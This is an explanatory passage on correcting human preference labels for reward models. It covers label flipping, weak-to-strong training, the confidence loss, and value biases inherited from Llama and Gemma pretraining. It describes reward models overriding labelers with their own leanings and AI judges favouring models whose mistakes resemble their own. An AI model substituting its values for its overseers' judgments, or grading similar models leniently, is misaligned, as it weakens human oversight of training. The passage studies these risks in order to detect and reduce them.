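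These results depend on an unusual standard of truth. The "human" answers came from the existing datasets, and the researchers thought many of those were wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label it contradicted (25% of Anthropic's and 20% of the summarization labels). They used the resulting labels as the truth in all their experiments.

To justify flipping labels, the researchers trained one policy on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy's answers with those of the model before this training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. The researchers concluded that flipping had corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible for the first dataset, but the second gain is small, and both results depend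 on one AI judge that was told to favor concise answers. Policies trained with RLTHF reached 58.1% and 62.3%. The researchers describe this as beating full human labeling, but their figures for full human labeling are the 55.7% and 60.2% from the flipped labels.

As with other automatic flipping, any bias the original labelers shared would end up in the corrected labels, and RLTHF would then score well by reproducing it. The comparison with random pairs has the same weakness. Targeting is clearly more efficient at fixing errors a reward model can detect, but this experiment couldn't count errors the model misses.

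RLTHF does have people check some of the pairs where the reward model agrees most strongly with the labels, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data. Anthropic's dataset has 161,000 training pairs, so people would see at most 161. That is enough to notice that the AI labeler has misunderstood the task, but a bias that spoiled 2% of the labels would appear in only about three of those pairs, which a developer could easily dismiss as isolated mistakes.

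### Who should judge, and with what tools

A better judge needs some advantage over the labeler on the question. A pharmacist with a dosing guide might have one when the question is about a child's dose of a painkiller. Seniority isn't enough, since the lawyers who compared legal documents also seemed to be swayed by length. There may be no better judge for the question about reporting a brother who cheats on his taxes. A developer who sends that pair to an ethicist is choosing whose values count, and should disclose that choice.

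Time and tools may matter more than a second opinion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people check preference labels under three conditions and measured how much each improved a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines and AI assistants and followed a detailed protocol. Each condition used different pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the unaided check may have had no effect.

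The protocol required judges to look up factual claims and had an AI model run any code. Judges could not rely entirely on an AI and were responsible for the final decision. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair. They also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial questions. These choices make the labels cleaner, but a reward model trained on them learns less about the questions that divide people.

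Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those rates, 500 judgments would cost $50 to $350, though a pharmacist would charge more. AI models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, two reward models, one trained only on human-checked labels, helped filter 40 million pairs down to 26 million.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. The researchers note that most benchmark labels come from automatic methods, so they also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on held-out human preferences. It agreed with 81.2% of them, while GPT-4o agreed with 74.3%.

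The team also had people check random samples of both the kept and the reversed labels, a step RLTHF largely skips. People agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. When two older reward models did the filtering, those figures were 71% and 60%. Automatic flipping was therefore far more reliable when the models doing it had learned from adjudicated labels. However, most of the 40 million original labels came from automatic methods rather than people, so the 92% mainly measures success at overruling AI labelers.

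### Should judges see the first label?

A judge who sees the first label may accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of influence in an experiment with 410 people, who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone and others saw an AI model's suggested themes. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. People working alone on one set of quotations took 54 seconds per item, while those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions helped.

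When the researchers used the assisted labels as the truth, the AI models' measured accuracy went up. Similarly, if adjudicators saw the labelers' choices, they might reverse fewer labels, and the developer would conclude that the labelers had been right.

Judges should therefore decide before they see the first label or any model's opinion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labeling project that revealed the AI's answer only after the labeler had recorded a judgment. An expert later reviewed the disagreements. The AI's answers sometimes reflected clues that people had missed. For example, someone who complains that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" is probably a vegetarian. Recording each judge's decision before and after the AI's answer is revealed keeps this benefit and shows how often judges change their decisions.

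Judges may also assume that every label they review is suspect and reverse too many. Mixing the randomly chosen pairs with the flagged ones, without marking which were flagged, gives judges less reason to assume this.

### AI help can correct judges or lead them

People who judge long or technical answers may need help, and AI models can supply critiques, fact checks or suggested answers. This help tends to improve their judgments when the AI is right. The table shows what happened in three sets of experiments when the AI was wrong.

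| What people saw | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | +8.0 points | +2.5 points |
| The AI's two likeliest answers, with reasons | +17.4 points | +5.3 points |
| The AI's three likeliest answers, with reasons | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| The task in parts, mostly with suggested answers | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

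The first row comes from Jain and colleagues and the second from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. Both studies looked at questions on which the AI was unsure, and neither gain in the last column was statistically significant. The other two rows come from the newest study, in which Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Without help, the majority vote of three people was right on about 36% of the questions the AI got wrong. With help, this fell to about 21%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with one kind of help and 64.5% with the other, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the drop on the questions the AI got wrong.

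The researchers had tried to prevent this by showing the three answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. But when the AI's top answer was wrong and a correct one was among the three, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on a deception test and 16% on a test about values. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the differences. The drop is still a serious warning because it was large and consistent.

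The form of help seems to matter. Jain and colleagues compared several versions of their fact-checking assistant. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped people most when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. The evidence no longer helped them, and an assistant that also showed its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

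There is less evidence here on critiques. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out flaws in answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Misleading AI help is especially harmful in a trusted sample. Suppose the judges in the length example use an assistant that also favors long answers, and its influence shrinks the 8-point difference to 4. The developer would estimate the corrected share at 58% instead of 54%, and the margin of error would not reflect this bias. AI judges can share errors with the models they assess, which increases the risk. A developer should have the assistant give judges evidence rather than verdicts, and have judges decide some of the random pairs without AI help. If the assisted judges favor longer answers more often than the unassisted ones, the assistant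 is probably biasing them.

### Approve corrections by a written rule

Even a good judge's decision isn't certain. Suppose labelers are right on 70% of pairs and judges on 90%, and their errors are independent. When a judge contradicts a labeler, the probability that the judge is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

If a second judge independently agrees with the first, the probability that the replacement label is correct rises from 79% to 97%. The developer could pay for a second judge when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise train on the replacement as a soft label of 79%.

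Someone also has to authorize the replacements. Approving them one by one is slow, and it allows a team to accept the corrections it likes and question the rest. It is better to approve a written rule before anyone sees how the corrections affect the reward model. The rule should settle:

- which questions qualify, such as those that a reference work can answer, and which don't, such as matters of taste or loyalty;
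- how the developer selects pairs, including how many it draws at random;
- who judges, what they see and which tools they may use;
- what evidence a judge must cite to replace a label, and what happens to pairs that the judge can't decide;
- when the findings may change labels that no judge has reviewed.

The last item needs a number. Flipping every label in a suspect group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose judges reverse 60 of 100 labels drawn at random from the group. The margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the share they would reverse in the whole group could be barely above 50%. A rule might require the entire range within the margin of error to be above 50%. Sixty reversals would just meet that requirement, but 55 would not.

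The developer should keep every original label next to its replacement and record how the pair was selected, what the judge decided before and after seeing other opinions, what evidence the judge cited, and which version of the rule applied. The selection method matters because only the random pairs can support an estimate like the 54%. The developer should keep some of those pairs out of training and use them to test the corrected reward model.

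With these records, the developer can compare policies trained on the original and the corrected labels. It can also check whether the corrections mostly affect one group of labelers, which might mean the judges are overruling a minority's values. If the judges turn out to be biased themselves, the developer can restore the original labels and train again.

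## When the model's judgment replaces the labelers'

A pharmacist who overturns a label about a child's dose can cite a dosing guide. Developers often have no such expert, or can pay one to check only a few hundred pairs, so they use the reward model to decide which other labels are wrong. The reward model may reject a label based on the rest of the labels, which is how averaging removes random errors. But labels that share a bias can't correct it. Unless the developer adds a rule, such as a length penalty, that correction has to come from the base model, the pretrained language model that the developer turned into the reward model.

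A base model learns from a huge amount of text before it is trained on labels. It picks up facts, such as which city is the capital of Australia, and leanings, such as a tendency to rank freedom above friendship. Both can lead a reward model to reject what its labelers chose, but the facts are a reason to trust it over its labels, while the leanings are a reason not to.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

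The best-known evidence that a model can outdo the labels it learns from is an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. It still makes many mistakes.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
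3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached.

They then measured how much of the distance to the ceiling the student covered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would stay at 60% and recover none of it.

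Student models outperformed their teachers in nearly every test. On 22 language tasks, such as answering science questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The researchers think this is because a large pretrained model already has much of the ability it needs, and the teacher's labels mainly bring it out.

Students did much worse at reward modeling, where they had to predict which chatbot answer people preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to write answers like those in the comparisons, without showing it which ones people preferred, added 10–20 percentage points. The best results, 30–40%, also required stopping the training at the ideal moment, which the researchers could find only by checking against the correct labels.

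The experiment tested whether a student can recover people's preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them. The "correct" labels were ordinary human preferences from ChatGPT's training data, so even a full recovery wouldn't have shown that a reward model can recover good judgments from its labelers' biased ones.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. Actual students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues changed the loss so that the student trains partly on its own opinion:

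$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{teacher's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's current verdict}$$

The label is a probability, and the student's verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose a developer used this loss on pairwise labels, and a labeler picked a flattering answer over an honest one. The flattering answer's label is 1, but the student gives that answer only a 40% chance, so the student's verdict is 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25, and training moves the student further toward the honest answer.

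For the largest students, the researchers raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so it passed 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. If the cutoff for a verdict is 50%, the target from then on matches the student's current answer whatever the label, so labels can directly reverse the student's answer only before that point.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. On reward modeling, the extra training on answers worked best.

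EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Students again consistently beat their teachers. The confidence loss helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. The original experiments had also shown little benefit for models of about this size. Training without the 10% of labels least consistent with the student's internal features worked worse than ordinary training on all the labels.

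The group compares the student's starting knowledge to a prior in Bayesian statistics. A rule that includes the teacher's mistakes predicts the teacher's labels better than the true rule, so the labels favor the mistaken rule. The student can still settle on the true rule if it started out strongly inclined toward it. The method can also go wrong if the student starts out inclined toward something false. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The group would expect the student to converge, after many rounds, on whatever rule is most natural to it, even one unrelated to the task.

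### Which mistakes a student copies

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out which of a teacher's errors a student copies. In their theory, each model computes a fixed set of features from an input, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. The student copies errors that its own main features can express. It may memorize other errors on the training examples, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new examples.

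Their simplest example has a true value $y$ and an unrelated quantity $z$, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The teacher's main feature mixes the two, and its best prediction is $0.6y + 0.49z$. The student has a clean feature for $y$ and none for $z$, so on new examples it predicts $0.6y$. The average squared errors are

$$\text{teacher: } 0.4^2 + 0.49^2 \approx 0.40, \qquad \text{student: } 0.4^2 = 0.16$$

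The student's error is much smaller even though it fitted the teacher's labels almost perfectly in training.

Now let $z$ be the length of an answer. The reward models that Fein and colleagues examined had an internal direction that tracked length. A student with features for both $y$ and $z$ would learn $0.6y + 0.49z$ in full, and its error would stay at 0.40. On this reasoning, a capable base model filters out errors that it has no feature for, but keeps labelers' biases toward length or confidence because it represents those features well. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry that human errors may be much easier to imitate for a model pretrained on human writing. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors in their experiments, but those teachers were small models.

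A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can express the largest error.

They also prove that unlabeled data can't establish whether the student has improved on its teacher. In one example, the same labels and student predictions fit two possible truths. Under one, the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and under the other it is 3 lower. Only correct labels can determine which is true. The number of correct labels needed depends on how much uncertainty the other evidence leaves, not on how many features the student has. The proofs cover simple learners whose predictions are a linear function of their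 labels, so they don't establish how many correct labels a real reward model would need.

### Different errors help, but capable models err alike

A student can also gain more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. To measure this, researchers have to allow for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. The basic measure is

$$\text{error similarity} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

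Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of questions by chance. If they match on 84%, their error similarity is 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and applied it to 12 teacher–student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students improved most on tasks where their errors were least like their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy between the two models.

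They also looked at questions that the teacher got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained by the teacher answered 42.2% of these correctly, so the teacher's labels evidently carried some knowledge that the larger model lacked. A reward model that overruled its labelers whenever it disagreed with them would lose such knowledge.

A developer can check one model's corrections with another model, but their agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The questions were multiple-choice and the models are now old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

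### Gains that shrink on other datasets

Most of these experiments test a student on examples like those it trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The students had 8 billion parameters and the teachers 1 to 2 billion.

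Some gains did not carry over to a second dataset. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, a Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on held-out pairs from that dataset, but only matched it on the second, RAIL. With the confidence loss, the student gained 3.3 points on Anthropic's data and did 0.3 points worse than its teacher on RAIL.

These were among the worst cases, and the paper's title makes the problem sound more general than it was. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. They fell short of the ceiling by an average of 1.0 point on familiar data and 6.4 points on the other datasets, but the researchers attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the teachers' labels. The rest came from differences between the datasets, which correct labels wouldn't have removed.

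Good results on several datasets wouldn't rule out a shared bias either, because these tests count each dataset's own labels as the truth.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in values

These experiments measure how accurate a model is, but give little evidence about what else it brings from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 wordings, and ranked each reward model's scores for possible one-word answers.

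To turn these rankings into a measure of values, they used word lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals), with words such as "success" and "capability". Another covers communion (relationships with others), with words such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the reward models weren't simply favoring certain words.

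The difference was a matter of degree. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about communion and none about agency. For the Llama group, they included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

The researchers also tested lists of moral words. The Llama group gave higher ranks to authority and fairness, and the Gemma group to care, loyalty and sanctity. These results are harder to interpret because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group gave the higher ranks whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a preference for the words than a moral view.

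### The difference starts before the labels

The ten reward models came from several developers who used different data, so the labels might have caused the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

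The formula for a trained policy gives another way to compare them. Training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so we can ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The researchers weighted the log ratio by each word's average probability in the two models, because otherwise words that neither model would ever use could dominate. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

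They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same labels and settings, so any lasting difference between the results had to come from the base models. The table also includes a test with Alibaba's Qwen and two reward models from another team.

| Base models | Preference pairs | Difference in values after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed early in training, then stopped closing |
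| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 | Shrank with more data, with about 100,000 pairs needed to overcome much of it |
| Qwen, compared with each of the others | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, trained to preserve the base model | Over 630,000 | Remained large |

In the first experiment, the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, so training longer on the same pairs probably wouldn't have helped. On that dataset, the difference between Qwen and the others didn't narrow. A hundred thousand pairs is also more than OpenAI's summarization dataset contains.

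The last row is harder to interpret because the other team's loss included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and that term might also preserve the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues didn't compare these reward models with otherwise identical ones trained without the term, so they don't determine the cause.

Scoring one word is very different from judging a full answer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in short phrases, but that is only modest evidence about full answers, which have many other qualities that could outweigh a leaning toward freedom or love. The study does show that reward models trained on identical labels can end up with different values, so at least one of them must depart from what the labelers would say. It doesn't show which, because the researchers didn't ask the labelers which words they preferred.

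### How overruling can magnify a leaning

Christian and colleagues trained their reward models to follow the labels, so any conclusion about overruling is an inference. If some leanings survive that training, a method that trusts the reward model over its labels should give those leanings more weight.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job in another city or stay near close friends. One answer stresses opportunity and the other stresses friendship, and labelers split evenly. The Llama reward model starts out leaning slightly toward opportunity, and the Gemma one slightly toward friendship. Ordinary training with enough labels on similar questions brings both models to a 50% preference for each answer. If the leanings last until the confidence loss takes over, that loss has a very different effect.

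| Weight on the reward model's own verdict ($\alpha$) | Llama: predicted share preferring opportunity | Gemma: predicted share preferring opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

In the middle row, at a training strength of 4, a policy that began by giving each answer half the time would end up stressing opportunity 99% of the time with the Llama reward model and 1% of the time with the Gemma one. The labels are the same in both cases, and no labeler made a mistake. Even if labelers preferred friendship by 60 to 40, the Llama reward model with $\alpha$ at 0.75 would predict that 85% prefer opportunity.

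Other methods that use a model's predictions to decide which labels are wrong carry the same risk. RE-PO, for example, gives a label less weight when the current model assigns it a low probability. Using a separate AI judge, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4, replaces one pretrained model's biases with another's.

The base model's knowledge can still be useful. If labelers share a false belief about vaccines, that knowledge may be the only thing in the process that contradicts it. But the confidence loss uses only the model's verdict, so the formula is the same whether the verdict is based on medical knowledge or on a preference for independence. As with the robot that has a wrong model of its human, the model's confidence when it overrules labelers is not evidence that it is right.

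### Staying close to the base model helps and hurts

One response would be to train harder on the labels, so that less of the base model remains. But this can make the reward model worse at everything else. Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset distorts general features that the base model learned from far more text. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the teacher's labels} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the base model's representation}$$

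The distance measures how much the student's internal numbers differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model. The table shows by how much a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, outperformed its teacher.

| Test data | Ordinary weak-to-strong training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 points | +3.6 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | +1.5 points | +8.2 points |
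| UltraFeedback | +4.8 points | +7.9 points |

The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data. Too strong a penalty also hurt results, and the weakest of the three strengths tested worked best.

Preserving the base model can improve a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions, but the reward models in Christian's study that were trained to do something similar kept a large difference in values. Both findings can hold because the same internal features could support general knowledge and leanings. Le and colleagues measured only agreement with labels, which might not change noticeably if a reward model ranked freedom a little above love. A developer who uses such a penalty should measure, at every strength it tries, the reward model's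 accuracy on other datasets and how far its values differ from those of a reward model built on another base model. A weaker penalty is the better choice if it keeps most of the accuracy and much less of the difference in values.

### Train on two base models

The controlled experiment with Llama and Gemma suggests a way to detect when a reward model is substituting its own values for the labelers'. A developer could train two reward models on the same labels with the same settings, using base models from different companies, then apply the same correction method to each and compare which labels they overrule.

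Suppose each overrules 500 of 5,000 labels on factual questions and 500 of 5,000 on questions of value. The similarity formula works here too, with "overruled" and "kept" in place of "wrong" and "right".

| Type of question | Labels that both overrule | Overlap expected by chance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 400 | 50 | 0.78 |
| Value | 100 | 50 | 0.11 |

The two reward models mostly reject the same labels on factual questions, but on questions of value, most overrulings depend on which company's model the developer happened to start from. The developer would find it hard to defend those overrulings to the labelers as corrections.

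The developer should also train each reward model twice, with the data in a different order each time. If two runs on the same base model overrule mostly the same value labels, the low similarity between Llama and Gemma comes from the base models. If the two runs also disagree, the overrulings are mostly random, and the method is unreliable for a different reason.

Disagreement between the two reward models is more informative than agreement. Their base models were trained on much of the same text, the reward models learned from the same labels, and capable models tend to make similar mistakes. If labelers tend to favor confident answers and both reward models learned this, both may overrule the same careful labelers. Adding a third base model would help only if it tended to make different mistakes.

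### Look at value questions separately

A single accuracy figure can hide cases where the model has substituted its judgment for the labelers', because good corrections on facts can make up for bad ones elsewhere. Before looking at the results, the developer should sort the overruled labels into factual questions, such as whether a dose is correct, and value questions, such as whether to report a brother for tax fraud. Prompts that raise both kinds of question need a separate judgment on each, or should go in the value group.

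On questions of value, the developer can check whether the reward model's overrulings mostly favor one side. For example, the developer could select 2,000 pairs in which one answer stresses independence and the other stresses relationships, with the labelers having favored each kind of answer in 1,000 pairs. If the reward model overrules 200 of these labels and is only correcting scattered mistakes, about 100 of the overrulings should favor independence, and chance would rarely produce more than 114. A count of 150 would suggest that the reward model is applying a preference of its own.

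This count could also reflect a bias that labelers really have, so the developer should repeat it with the second base model. It also helps to ask each question in reverse, as Christian and colleagues did with the best and worst things ever. If a reward model's scores reflect a preference for independence, "independence" should score high as an answer to what matters most and low as an answer to what matters least. If it scores high both times, the model may just give that word high scores whatever the question.

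### Keep some trusted labels hidden

Neither comparison shows which side is right. To find out, the developer needs trusted labels that were not used to train the reward model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. Repeated checking can make even a good test unreliable, because the developer gradually picks whatever happens to score well on it. Burns and colleagues consulted the correct labels many times while developing their methods, so they held their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that work.

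The hidden labels should cover a random sample of the pairs that the reward model overruled, with factual and value questions in separate samples. Suppose judges decide 200 pairs of each kind without knowing what the labelers or the reward model chose. They side with the reward model on 160 of the factual pairs (80%, with a margin of error of about 6 points) and 104 of the value pairs (52%, with a margin of about 7). By the judges' standard, the factual overrulings are mostly improvements, but the value overrulings are about as good as chance.

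For value questions, the judges have to come from the group whose views the labels are meant to represent. As with adjudication, the sample should also include some pairs that the reward model didn't overrule, and some prompts from a source it didn't train on.

AI judges are a poor substitute for people here. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% compared with 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test). Accuracy explained some of the differences in grades, but similarity still mattered after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the AI judge and the reward model share a base model or make similar mistakes,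 the judge may approve the overrulings that the test is meant to catch.
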